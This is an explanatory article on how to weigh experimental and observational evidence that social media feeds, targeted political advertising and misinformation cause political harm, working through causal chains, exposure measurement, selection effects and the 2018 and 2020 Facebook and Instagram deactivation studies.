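# Does social media cause political harm? How to judge the evidence from experiments on feeds, advertisements and misinformation

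## What is claimed, and what would count as political harm

Nearly 5 billion people worldwide use social media, according to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025). Since about 2016, politicians, journalists and much of the public have blamed the platforms for pushing people towards extreme views and for spreading falsehoods that swing elections. Researchers have been testing both charges ever since, and much of their continuing disagreement is about method. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, see no compelling evidence that false content on social media has done harm on a massive scale. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reply, in effect, that the experiments people cite for that view tend to understate whatever effect there is.

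### How a feed and an advertisement reach a person

A feed is the scrolling list of posts that a user sees on opening the app. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. In an algorithmic feed, the platform's software chooses and orders the posts, usually by predicting what the user will do with each one. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, Facebook's software gathers the available posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, cuts them to about 500 with a quick model, and sorts those by a score. Meta says the score uses more than 100 prediction models, including ones that estimate how likely the user is to comment on a post, share it or spend time looking at it. X (formerly Twitter) has published how it calculates its score. The software multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight and adds up the products. *Why Does Misinformation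 Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. With those weights, a post that a user has a 2% chance of replying to and a 10% chance of liking scores (0.02 × 13.5) + (0.10 × 0.5) = 0.32. A post with a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like scores 0.27 and appears lower down. In August 2026 X published a new reply weight of 5.0. If the weight on a like is still 0.5, the two posts now score 0.15 and 0.23, so the second appears above the first.

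An advertiser, by contrast, pays to show people a message and starts by specifying who they should be. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) lists the criteria Facebook offers, which are age, education, location down to the neighbourhood, and more than 50,000 interests. The advertiser can also upload a list of names or phone numbers, which Facebook matches to accounts and can extend to "lookalike" users who resemble them. All of these tools can be used to exclude people too. Few budgets cover the whole audience, so Facebook then chooses which people in it see the advertisement. It runs an instant auction for each slot, and The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* describes how the auction combines the bid with the advertisement's quality and the likelihood that the user will engage with it.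 The advertiser therefore never fully controls who sees the message. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) tested this with near-copies of real campaign advertisements and found that Facebook delivered them to more people, for less money, when the audience shared the campaign's party.

### The two claims as causal chains

"Social media is bad for democracy" is too loose to test. Written out as a chain, the claim has links that a researcher can check one at a time. The claim about feeds runs:

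feed → exposure → changed attitude → changed conduct → harm to a political system

The claim is that ranking by predicted engagement favours posts that provoke, which increases users' exposure to them (exposure means what a person was actually shown, not what was available). Users then grow more hostile to the other party or more extreme, some of them act on it, and institutions suffer. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) presents the middle of this chain as a worry that feeds may raise hostility towards opposing parties, and that this hostility may put trust in democratic institutions at risk. Budak and colleagues quote a much stronger claim from a *New York Times* opinion piece, that YouTube may be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st ...". Radicalisation here means moving towards extremist beliefs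 or towards supporting or using political violence.

The claim about elections runs:

message → targeting → false belief → changed vote

Someone writes a false message, targeting delivers it to the people most likely to fall for it, they believe it, and they vote differently or stay at home. Sapiezynski and colleagues explain that targeting in particular alarms people because a campaign can tell each narrow group something different without anyone outside the group knowing. To change an election, enough votes must also change in the right places.

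Effects usually shrink as they pass along a chain like this. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a false message reaches 10% of voters, one in twenty of those comes to believe it, and one in ten of the believers votes differently as a result. That is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10, or five voters in every 10,000. In a state with six million voters, 3,000 people would vote differently. An effect that small would go unnoticed in most years, but it could be important in a close election, since George W. Bush carried Florida in 2000 by 537 votes, less than a fifth of that number.

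Two complications apply to both chains. First, causation can run backwards. A person with extreme views may look for extreme posts, so the attitude explains the exposure. This is called selection, and it causes most of the difficulty in the field. Second, a chain can hold without one of its links. For example, a post can change conduct without changing attitudes by telling an already furious person where and when to turn up.

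Three events led people to believe these claims. The first was the 2016 US election, in which Donald Trump's campaign ran up to 175,000 variants of one advertisement in a day, according to Sapiezynski and colleagues, and a Russian company, the Internet Research Agency, bought thousands of targeted advertisements. Two years later a whistleblower revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Trump, had built psychological profiles from Facebook users' data. The second was the Myanmar army's atrocities against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. UN investigators reported on them in August 2018, and Euronews (2018) quoted their finding that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". The third came in January 2021, when a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying his defeat. None of these events is a test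 of the claims, because nobody can rerun the 2016 election, for example, without Facebook.

### When a change is a harm

Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, reviewed 496 articles and coded each change as good or bad for democracy, counting more participation as good, for example, and more polarisation as bad. They acknowledge that they had to make these judgements to answer their question. The judgements are easier for some outcomes than for others.

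| Outcome | Usual measure | When a change is a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and false belief | Quizzes on the news; rating true and false statements | When people know less or believe more falsehoods |
| Issue attitudes | Survey questions on policy | Not in itself; movement towards extremist beliefs is |
| Affective polarisation | Warmth towards one's own party minus warmth towards the other, each from 0 to 100 | Disputed |
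| Trust in elections | Survey questions on whether officials count votes fairly | When trust falls although the count was fair |
| Participation | Petitions, donations, protests, political posts | Rarely; it depends on what people take part in |
| Turnout | Voter records or self-report | When deception or discouragement keeps people at home |
| Vote choice | Self-report or local results | Not in itself; when deception moved the vote |
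| Support for violence | Survey questions | When it rises |
| Violence | Police and incident records | When it rises |

Campaigns exist to persuade, so an honest advertisement that moves a voter from one party to another does no harm, whichever way the voter moves. An experiment that finds a feed shifting its users to the right or left has therefore found an effect, possibly an important one, but not yet a harm. Whether the effect is harmful depends on how it was produced, for example by a lie or by a deliberate tilt in the ranking that the platform did not disclose. This is why the election chain includes false belief as an intermediate step. A study that measures votes but not beliefs cannot distinguish deception from ordinary campaigning.

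Political participation usually counts as a good, and Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues code it that way, from sharing a political post to protesting under an oppressive regime. Most of the associations they found for participation were beneficial. The coding holds only on average, though, since the people who broke into the Capitol were also participating. Discouraging people from voting is more clearly a harm. According to Sapiezynski and colleagues, the 2016 Trump campaign used Facebook's tools to reach Democratic voters and dissuade them from voting, which people can object to whichever party they support.

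It is hard to decide whether affective polarisation, which many of the experiments measure, counts as a political harm. The fear is that people who hate the other party will forgive their own party anything, including attacks on the rules of democracy. *Putting the affect into affective polarisation* sets out that argument and finds the evidence for it mixed. Surveys sometimes show a weak correlation between dislike of the other side and anti-democratic attitudes, but laboratory studies that manipulate the dislike find no direct relationship. One of these studies made participants like the opposing party more by leading them to believe they were playing a money-sharing game with an unusually generous supporter of it. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* used surveys to split Americans into thirds by affective polarisation. The most polarised third gave the most support to censorship that favours their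 own party, but the least polarised third gave the most support to political violence. However, *Political Polarization and Wellbeing* cites studies following people over time that suggest affective polarisation weakens support for democratic norms, and experiments in which it increased belief in falsehoods that suited a person's own group.

A more basic objection comes from the communication scholars Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor, who argue in an article summarised by Furl in *A review and provocation* that some polarisation is good for democracy. Much research treats an earlier, less polarised America as the healthy baseline, but white authoritarian governments ran the southern states then, and both parties largely put up with it. People who challenge such an order will polarise a country. That seems right, but it applies to movements with a cause and does little to defend a feed that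 makes people angrier at each other about nothing in particular. A rise in affective polarisation is best read as a warning sign whose link to actual harm remains unproven.

Violence is clearly a political harm, but it is hard to measure because violent acts are so rare that a study of several thousand people will usually contain none. Researchers therefore ask about support for violence instead. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment on feeds, had ten main outcomes, fixed in advance, including support for partisan violence and how much support for it people think exists. But expressing support for violence in a survey is very different from committing it, and only the act is the harm that people have in mind.

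### Random assignment, worked by hand

Most studies in this field compare people who use social media a lot with people who use it less. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 articles and counted 24 with causal evidence, leaving out studies of voting-advice apps. The others have a selection problem, because heavy users differ from light users in ways that have nothing to do with the platform.

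In an invented example, ten people use an algorithmic feed, and a researcher wants to know whether a chronological feed would make them less hostile to the other party. If she asks for volunteers, she may get the five calmest people, who would score lower on hostility whichever feed they used. So she puts all ten names in a hat and draws five. Those five, the treatment group, get a chronological feed for a month. The other five, the control group, keep the algorithmic feed. Nothing about a person influences the draw, so with enough people the two groups start out similar in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure.

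After a month, she records each person's affective polarisation. The control group scores 40, 40, 50, 60 and 60, an average of 50. The treatment group scores 38, 38, 48, 58 and 58, an average of 48. The estimated effect is −2 points.

To judge the size of this effect, we can compare it with the standard deviation (SD), which describes how far people typically are from their group's average. In the control group the distances are −10, −10, 0, 10 and 10. Their squares add up to 400. Dividing by four, one fewer than the number of people, gives 100, and the square root of that is 10. The effect is 2 points, or 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. Researchers like the unit because it lets them compare results measured on different scales, such as a 100-point scale and a 5-point one.

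The −2 could still be luck, since another draw from the hat would have produced different groups. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that are plausible given the data. Its width depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that luck alone would produce. With five people in each group and an SD of 10, the standard error is the square root of (10²/5 + 10²/5), or 6.3. For groups this small the interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either way, from roughly −17 to +13, so she has learned almost nothing from the experiment. With 1,000 people in each group and the same averages and SD, the standard error would fall to 0.45 and the multiplier to about 2. The interval would then run from −2.9 to −1.1, which excludes zero. In a real study, *Uncommon and nonpartisan* puts the difference in affective polarisation between Democrats and Republicans at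 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.2.

An interval that includes zero does not show that there is no effect. Headlines would report both the ten-person study and a study with an interval from −0.3 to +0.3 as finding "no significant effect", but only the second would have ruled out effects larger than 0.3 in either direction.

### Compared with what?

The −2 in the example is the effect of one month on a chronological feed compared with one more month on an algorithmic feed, among people who had long used the algorithmic one and whose friends were still using it. The number may be different if any of those conditions changes, so it should not be read as "the effect of social media". An experiment that pays people to leave a platform compares staying with whatever they do instead, which might be reading a newspaper or opening another app.

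Nobody can observe the same person or country both with and without social media, so every method needs a stand-in for the missing case. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that so many people now use social media that researchers cannot find non-users who resemble the rest of the population. Researchers therefore run experiments in which users quit, but the effect of quitting need not be the reverse of the effect of joining. Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate this with Duolingo, a language-learning app. If long-standing users were paid to give it up for a week, they would speak the language about as well as before, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. This is a strong objection to treating a small effect of quitting as proof that years of use did no damage. It has much less force if the question is what quitting would do for people now, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues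 accept that such a study can inform a person's decision to take a break.

Claims about the harm of political advertisements usually compare the present with a world that has none, but removing the advertisements can have political effects too. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) announced that the company would stop carrying such advertisements there, and the ban took effect on 6 October 2025. Google also left the market. In September 2026 Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) argued that the disappearance of online political advertising had probably helped to shape a state election in Saxony-Anhalt, on the grounds that the far-right AfD had hardly used such advertising and its rivals had lost it. Before Germany's federal election of 2025 the AfD accounted for 2.75% of political advertising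 spending on the major platforms, and the Greens spent around ten times as much. Those figures show that the Greens had more advertising to lose, but whether any votes moved is a guess, because we can't observe the same election with the advertisements still running.

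## Measuring who sees what, and separating exposure from choice

Both causal chains start with a person seeing something, so researchers first need to find out who saw the content and how much of it they saw. Facebook has data on which posts it showed to whom, but outside researchers usually don't, and most of the numbers in public debate come from substitutes for that data.

### Finding out what people saw

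The cheapest substitute for tracking exposure is to ask people about it. *Exposure to health misinformation on social media across key health domains*, a review of survey studies, separates questions about how often people think they see misinformation from questions about whether they have seen a particular false claim. Answers about frequency depend on what each person counts as misinformation. According to Budak and colleagues, Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, roughly ten times the share that researchers found when they tracked browsing and Twitter use in 2016. Questions about a particular claim rely on memory, and someone who believes a claim may remember it better than someone who dismissed it. That alone would make reported exposure correlate with belief.

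Web tracking doesn't rely on memory. Volunteers install software that logs the pages they visit, and researchers count the visits to untrustworthy sites. But many people see a false story as a headline in a feed and never click on it, and Budak and colleagues acknowledge that tracking studies typically lack data on what people saw inside the platforms, especially on phones. A browser extension gets closer by copying the posts in a feed as the page loads, but it generally works on a computer rather than in a phone app, and only for people willing to install it. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, note that platforms have restricted access to their data since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Researchers therefore often use extensions or scraping (copying web pages automatically), and both have their own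 biases.

Platform logs cover every user and every view, including on phones. The companies decide who may use them, and they usually release totals rather than individual records. Researchers and journalists who can't get the logs use counts of likes, shares and comments instead. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) gives the example of twenty false stories that drew 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments, but this figure doesn't show what proportion of people saw them. Engagement data can also make falsehoods look more common than they are. Budak and colleagues cite an American study of Facebook links in which 7.0% of clicks on links publicly shared at least 100 times went to fake-news sites, compared with 2.5% in representative data.

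### Deciding what counts as false

Researchers can't check billions of posts individually, so most rate the sources instead. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) uses scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites on nine criteria. This method can overcount misinformation, because untrustworthy sites also publish true stories, and undercount it, because posts without links get no rating. When Li and Gao matched posts on X to lists of good and bad sources, they could label only about 2.2% of their records, with 0.82% of the total labelled low-credibility and 1.38% high-credibility. Low-credibility content could therefore be reported as less than 1% of all the records or more than a third of the labelled ones.

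Fact-checkers rate the post itself, so they can catch a false video or block of text, but they check only a small part of what people post. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, found about 114,000 widely shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false. Only about 16,000 of them came from a source classed as untrustworthy, meaning one with at least two false ratings, so a study of sources alone would have missed most of the false posts. Facebook's rules also barred fact-checkers from rating politicians' own statements on their Pages (public profiles for organisations and public figures).

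Neither method works well for stories that are accurate but misleading. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, gives the example of a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Nobody had evidence that the vaccine caused the death. It was the most shared story on Facebook in the first quarter of 2021. A list of untrustworthy sites would have missed it, because the *Tribune* is a credible newspaper.

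### A few people account for most of it

The first careful measurements came from the 2016 US election. Budak and colleagues report that 490 untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the time of the vote. The fifth of Americans with the most conservative news diets made 62% of those visits. On Twitter, untrustworthy sources supplied 6.7% of the political links that people saw, and 1% of users accounted for 80% of the exposures. On average, then, someone in that 1% saw about 400 times as many such links as someone in the other 99%.

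Platform-wide data became available with the 2020 election, when Meta gave a team of outside academics access to its records. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023) covered 208 million American users. For each political news story, it compared the people who could have seen it in their feeds, those who did see it, and those who engaged with it, for example by clicking or sharing. Conservatives and liberals were more segregated at each step. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, puts the segregation index at about 0.35 for those who saw the news, calculated by website.

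The index is the conservative share of the audience for the news that the average conservative sees, minus the same share for the news that the average liberal sees. It would be about 0.35 if Facebook had only two news sites, each with 100 readers, and site A had 80 conservatives and 20 liberals while site B had the reverse. For the average conservative, the conservative share of the audience would be (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68. For the average liberal it would be (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.32, so the index would be 0.36.

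The real figure may be higher, because a newspaper with a mixed readership can run one story that conservatives share and another that liberals share. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* makes this point and warns against blaming Facebook's ranking. Which of the available posts people saw also depends on how often they open the app and how far they scroll. An earlier study of 10.1 million users, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, found that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than the ranking did. Still, in the 2020 data, a substantial part of the news had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no equivalent of that size on the left, and most of the misinformation was in that part. But posts with links to political news made up only 3.9% of what Americans saw on Facebook, according to Iyer.

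González-Bailón and colleagues then followed how posts spread. They started from about one billion posts that American adults had reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021, but for privacy reasons had detailed data only on the 12.1 million reshared at least 100 times. Of these, 114,000, or just under 1%, were false. Ordinary users, rather than Pages or Groups, had started 89% of the false posts. False posts spread more slowly than others, passing from friend to friend in long chains, and the people who reshared them tended to be older and more conservative. The team estimates that about 1% of users did most of this resharing, and that millions of others saw the posts.

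On Twitter in 2016, 1% of users accounted for most of the exposure to false content, whereas on Facebook in 2020, about 1% did most of the spreading and their audience was much wider. The Facebook data therefore give less support to the idea that false content stays among people who went looking for it.

Facebook's rules probably shaped the pattern. In 2020 it reduced the reach of Pages and Groups that had repeatedly posted content rated false, but it did not penalise individual users in the same way until 2021. It also brought in emergency "break the glass" measures around the election. Widely shared false posts were collecting about 50 million views a day in July and close to none just before the vote. Views jumped the day after the election, faded again, and rose in December after Facebook had relaxed the measures. González-Bailón and colleagues think moderation is the simplest explanation,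 since interest in politics should rise before an election. They can't prove it, because nobody ran a comparison and Meta did not give the academics the details they requested about the measures. If they are right, exposure to false posts was unusually low in 2020, partly because Facebook was working hard to limit it.

Newer evidence doesn't replace these data. Facebook has changed, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that its users now see less news. On Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found that 0.13% of users had shared any link to a low-credibility source, and that ten accounts had posted 62% of those links. These figures again cover only sharing, so they don't show who saw the links.

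Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) gives much higher figures. The fact-checkers behind it worked in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. They collected posts by keyword, drew 500 per platform and country so that widely viewed posts were likelier to come up, and sorted them. They define prevalence as:

misinformation ÷ (misinformation + credible posts + unverifiable posts)

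By this measure TikTok stood at 25%, Facebook at 15%, X at 11% and LinkedIn at 1%. But the denominator covers only a few contentious topics, such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine. If one TikTok view in ten concerned those topics (an invented figure), the 25% would become 2.5% of what people watch. Half the keywords were either ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". Amarasinghe and colleagues, some of whom belong to the same project, found in its earlier round of data that the choice of keywords can add more uncertainty than sampling does. Only 12% of the false posts concerned national politics, while 43% concerned health. Science Feedback had asked all six platforms for random samples, citing an EU law that gives researchers access to public data, but only LinkedIn supplied one.

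### Is the threat overstated or understated?

Budak and colleagues argue that exposure to false and extreme content is rare and falls mostly on a small fringe who want it. Much of their case is that view counts that sound large can be a tiny share of what people see. In 2020 *The New York Times* reported that a deceptively edited video of Joe Biden had drawn more than 17 million views across several platforms. In early 2023 the 20 most viewed posts on American Facebook had 776 million views in three months, which was 0.04% of the total. That implies nearly two trillion views, of which 17 million would be around one in 100,000. Fake-news websites make up 0.1% of Americans' media diet, counting television as well as the internet.

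Budak and colleagues add that the typical person sees even less of this content than the average suggests, since a few heavy consumers pull the average up. Because messages quickly lose their effect on attitudes, they think harm is unlikely to build up in someone who sees a false story now and then. Heavy consumers tend to seek the material out, and the paper cites work on YouTube in which algorithmic recommendations seldom pointed to extremist channels. Budak and colleagues conclude that demand explains who sees such content better than algorithms do. They limit this conclusion to the United States and Western Europe and expect more exposure elsewhere. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding and dealing with false or misleading content went to countries other than the US.

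The same issue of *Nature* carried the opposite case, which Scientific American quotes as saying that online misinformation is a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024), Ecker, Tay and colleagues, including the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, argue that misinformation is not negligible under a reasonably inclusive definition, and that it does change important beliefs and behaviour. The definition matters because one misleading story from a respectable newspaper, like the vaccine headline, can reach more people than a whole list of fake-news sites. In *Misinformation as strategy* (2026), Ecker, Spearing and colleagues add that a steady supply of falsehood can leave people unsure that anything is true, a harm that counting false beliefs would miss.

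The two camps disagree less about the numbers than about what to count. Budak and colleagues have the stronger case on material that someone has identified as false or untrustworthy, where every American dataset supports them. Nobody has comparable figures for content that is accurate but misleading, so no one has shown whether total exposure is small or large. Even a settled figure for exposure would not show what effect the exposure has.

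Researchers now disagree about how far misinformation causes the behaviour blamed on it. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that nobody should ignore misinformation, but say that the same roots, such as widespread mistrust, lead people both to consume it and to act in the ways that others blame on it. For example, a parent who distrusts doctors may read that vaccines are dangerous and refuse them, but might have refused them anyway. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that mistrust makes people receptive to false claims, which then add to the mistrust. Both accounts predict that people who see more misinformation will hold more extreme views, so a correlation between the two can't show which account is right.

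### Selection, with numbers

Whenever a researcher compares people who saw something with people who did not, the difference between them has two parts:

observed gap = effect on the exposed + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose that 60% of the heavy viewers of some invented channel distrust elections, against 20% of everyone else. The gap is 40 points, and a newspaper could truthfully report that viewers are three times as likely to distrust elections. Now call H the percentage of heavy viewers who would distrust elections today if they had never started watching. Then:

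60 − 20 = (60 − H) + (H − 20)

This holds for any value of H, because H cancels out. The first bracket is the effect of the channel on its viewers, and the second is selection. But nobody can observe H. If it is 20, the channel caused the whole gap, and if it is 60, the channel had no effect.

A survey from before the viewing can help estimate H. If 55% of the future heavy viewers and 20% of the others already distrusted elections, and nothing else would have changed in the meantime, H is 55. The two groups were already 35 points apart, so the channel can account for only 5 of the 40 points.

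Even the 5-point estimate is uncertain, partly because of earlier exposure. "Before" in a study normally means before the first survey, and by then many of these people may have spent years watching similar channels. If only 40% of them would have distrusted elections had they never watched such channels, then the viewing has raised distrust by 20 points, and the study measured only the last 5. This is the same problem as with the language app, in a different kind of study.

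The other problem is that distrust may already have been changing differently in the two groups. Perhaps it was rising by 3 points a year among the future heavy viewers because a politician they admired kept saying that elections were rigged. Without the channel, H would then have reached 58 after a year, so the channel's effect is 2 points. The error can also go the other way. If their party had just won an election and their distrust would have fallen to 45% without the channel, the channel's effect is 15 points.

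A panel survey, which interviews the same people several times, can help. With three or four rounds before the viewing began, a researcher can at least check whether the groups were already drifting apart. Panels can also show which change came first, and Budak and colleagues cite panel data in which affective polarisation predicted later media use and not the reverse. But if the rounds are six months apart, a person can get angry, find a channel and get angrier between two interviews. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a recommendation system makes this problem worse, because it learns from what a person watches, its recommendations shift the person's tastes, and it then learns from the new tastes. Data from a single point in time can't show how much of that loop the person started.

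Researchers use statistical controls to compare people who are alike on whatever the survey measured. Controlling for party means comparing heavy viewers with others who support the same party. If that cuts the gap from 40 points to 15, the remaining 15 still combines an effect with a smaller selection gap. If two people share an age, party and education but only one watches the channel every night, they differ in some other way that led that person to it, and the survey may not have asked about it. Adding more controls can also make the estimate worse. If the channel makes people distrust newspapers, and that leads them to distrust elections, controlling for distrust of newspapers removes part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

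### Supplying the willing few

Content may still affect people who already agreed with it and sought it out, so selection alone does not show that platforms are harmless, though their defenders sometimes argue that it does. If heavy viewers of a channel are 1% of 200 million adults and the channel raises the share of them who distrust elections by 5 percentage points, the national figure rises by 0.05 points, which no survey would detect. That is still 100,000 more people who distrust elections, all from a group that was already among the most suspicious. The few who want the material can also spread it to people who never sought it, as those who reshared false posts on Facebook did.

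Besides hosting this material, platforms let some of its publishers earn money. Science Feedback estimates that 81% of eligible low-credibility channels on YouTube earn money through the platform, compared with 90% of high-credibility ones. On Facebook the figures are 22% and 51%. It also reports that an account on X that repeatedly posts misinformation gets about ten times as much engagement per post as a credible source with a similar following. This doesn't show that X promotes such accounts, because their followers may simply be keener.

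Budak and colleagues also think platforms bear some responsibility when users seek out extreme content themselves. They want platforms to publish exposure figures for the heaviest consumers as well as for the average user, and to be held accountable for tools, such as subscriptions and payments, that let suppliers of extreme content reach these people and profit from them. Because the most exposed group is so small, experiments on ordinary users have difficulty detecting effects on it. A study that recruits 2,000 ordinary users will include about 20 of the most exposed 1%. If it shifted the views of those 20 people by 30 points and no one else's, the average would move by 0.3 points.

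## Paying people to leave: deactivation studies

To learn how much of the difference between users and non-users a platform causes, researchers need some people to stop using it for a reason unrelated to their politics. Deactivation studies do this by lottery. Researchers find users who would give up a platform for a certain payment, pay a randomly chosen group of them to stay off it for a few weeks, and survey everyone afterwards.

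*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports the first large deactivation study, run before the 2018 US midterm elections. Its appendix lists earlier experiments, including one in which 63 people spent three minutes looking at either their Facebook profile or a mirror, and another in which 84 college women spent 20 minutes either browsing Facebook or researching ocelots. For the 2018 study, the researchers showed recruitment advertisements to 1.9 million Americans, of whom 2,897 finished the first survey and entered the draw that assigned the treatment. The treatment group left Facebook for the four weeks before the vote.

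People who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They reported being happier, and they went on using Facebook much less after the payments stopped. Their issue polarisation fell by 0.10 SD and their affective polarisation by 0.06 SD, though the second fall could have been due to chance. They also knew less about the news, by 0.19 SD. On this evidence, Facebook was making Americans better informed and somewhat more divided.

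### How the 2020 study worked

Two years later some of the same economists repeated the exercise on Facebook and Instagram with Meta's help. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that shows what such a study has to guard against.

Meta drew a random sample of American adults who had logged in during the past month and put an invitation in their feeds between 31 August and 12 September 2020. The researchers asked anyone who clicked whether they would leave the platform for one week for $25, and for six weeks for $150. Only people who were willing to leave continued in the study. Asking everyone before random assignment matters because, if the researchers had made the offer only to the treatment group, people who disliked it would have dropped out of that group but not the other.

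After a first survey, the lottery put 27% of participants in the treatment group and 73% in the control group. The control group was larger because each treated person cost much more, so this split gave more precise estimates for the same budget. The main analysis covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been spending more than 15 minutes a day on the platform.

The control group also had to leave for the first week, in return for the $25. Both groups therefore went through the same steps and knew they were in a study about quitting, and they differed only in how long they stayed away and how much they earned. This made it less likely that one group would answer the surveys differently just because it felt it was the one being tested. But because everyone took the first week off, the study measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

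Meta switched off the accounts from 23 September. It restored the control group's on 30 September and the treatment group's on 4 November, the day after the election. Participants could still use Messenger and WhatsApp, and could log back in to the main platform at any time. Those who did lost the payment, but the researchers asked them to keep answering the surveys. Meta's records showed who had gone back.

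The second survey opened on 4 November and a third followed in December. The team also matched participants to public records of campaign donations and to state voting records, because people often say they voted when they didn't. In the Facebook study, 5,691 participants let the researchers track which apps they used on their phones.

Meta paid for the study, and some of the academics had previously received grants or fees from the company. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, took no payment for the project, and had an agreement that Meta could not block publication. They registered their analysis plan before they had the results, so nobody could choose the outcomes to suit the findings.

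### The effect of the offer and the effect of leaving

Some people who took the offer still used the platform. Before the study, about 90% of participants used it on a given day. During the five weeks when only the treatment group was being paid to stay off, 15 to 20% of that group still used it on a given day, while the control group had returned to about 90%. If we use the 15% figure, the offer cut daily use by (0.90 − 0.15) ÷ 0.90, or about 83%.

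Dropping the people who went back and comparing the rest with the control group would bring back the selection problem that the lottery was meant to remove. The people who went back probably differ from those who stayed off. Some may have logged in because they didn't want to miss the last week of the campaign, and without them the treatment group would contain too many people who cared little about it.

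The safe comparison is between the groups exactly as the lottery drew them, including everyone who broke the rules. This gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being offered the money. It is smaller than the effect of leaving, since some of the people offered the money didn't leave. To estimate the effect on those who did, researchers scale it up:

effect of leaving = difference between the groups as assigned ÷ share by which use fell

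In the 2020 study, leaving Facebook reduced an index of political participation by 0.167 SD. The offer cut use by 83%, so the two assigned groups must have differed by about 0.167 × 0.83, or 0.139 SD. If the offer had cut use by only half, the same effect of leaving would have produced a difference of about 0.084 SD.

The scaled-up figure is called the local average treatment effect. "Local" means that it describes only the people who left because of the $150, not those who would never have agreed or those who took the offer but kept using the platform. The calculation assumes that the offer changed people only by changing their use of the platform, so that, for example, the extra $125 didn't affect their politics. It also assumes that staying away on half the days has half the effect of staying away on all of them.

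### What changed before the 2020 election

The study had eight main outcomes. The figures below are effects of leaving, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | −0.167 SD | −0.090 SD |
| Political knowledge | −0.033 SD (−0.069 to 0.003) | No clear effect (−0.028 to 0.050) |
| Affective polarisation | −0.031 SD (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 SD (−0.064 to 0.003) |
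| Issue polarisation | No clear effect; larger than 0.04 SD ruled out | No clear effect; larger than 0.04 SD ruled out |
| Belief that the election was legitimate | No clear effect; larger than 0.04 SD ruled out | No clear effect; larger than 0.04 SD ruled out |
| Turnout | No clear effect; larger than about 1.6 percentage points ruled out | No clear effect; larger than about 1.6 percentage points ruled out |
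| Favourability towards Trump | −0.013 SD (−0.030 to 0.005) | No clear effect (−0.014 to 0.021) |
| Vote for Trump (score from −1 to 1) | −0.026 (−0.046 to −0.005) | No clear effect (−0.012 to 0.034) |

Leaving either platform reduced political participation, and these are the only two results in the table that met the study's standard of proof. The index counted six activities, including protesting, donating and trying to persuade someone how to vote. Most of the drop came from two online activities, posting about politics and signing petitions. Someone who has left Facebook has one less place to post, so this is close to a mechanical effect. Turnout didn't change in either the survey or the voting records.

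The small effect on knowledge combines two larger effects in opposite directions. People who left Facebook were worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 SD. They were less likely to know, for instance, that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. By comparison, college graduates outscored non-graduates on the same questions by 0.54 SD. But those who left were slightly better, by 0.042 SD, at telling true statements from false ones circulating at the time. In particular, they were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, or that a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son proved that Biden had taken bribes. This second effect did not pass the study's test for significance. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) used two large panel surveys with online tracking, one on the 2020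 election and one on the pandemic, and found that using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false. That is weaker evidence than an experiment, but an effect of 0.042 SD is small enough that both studies could be right.

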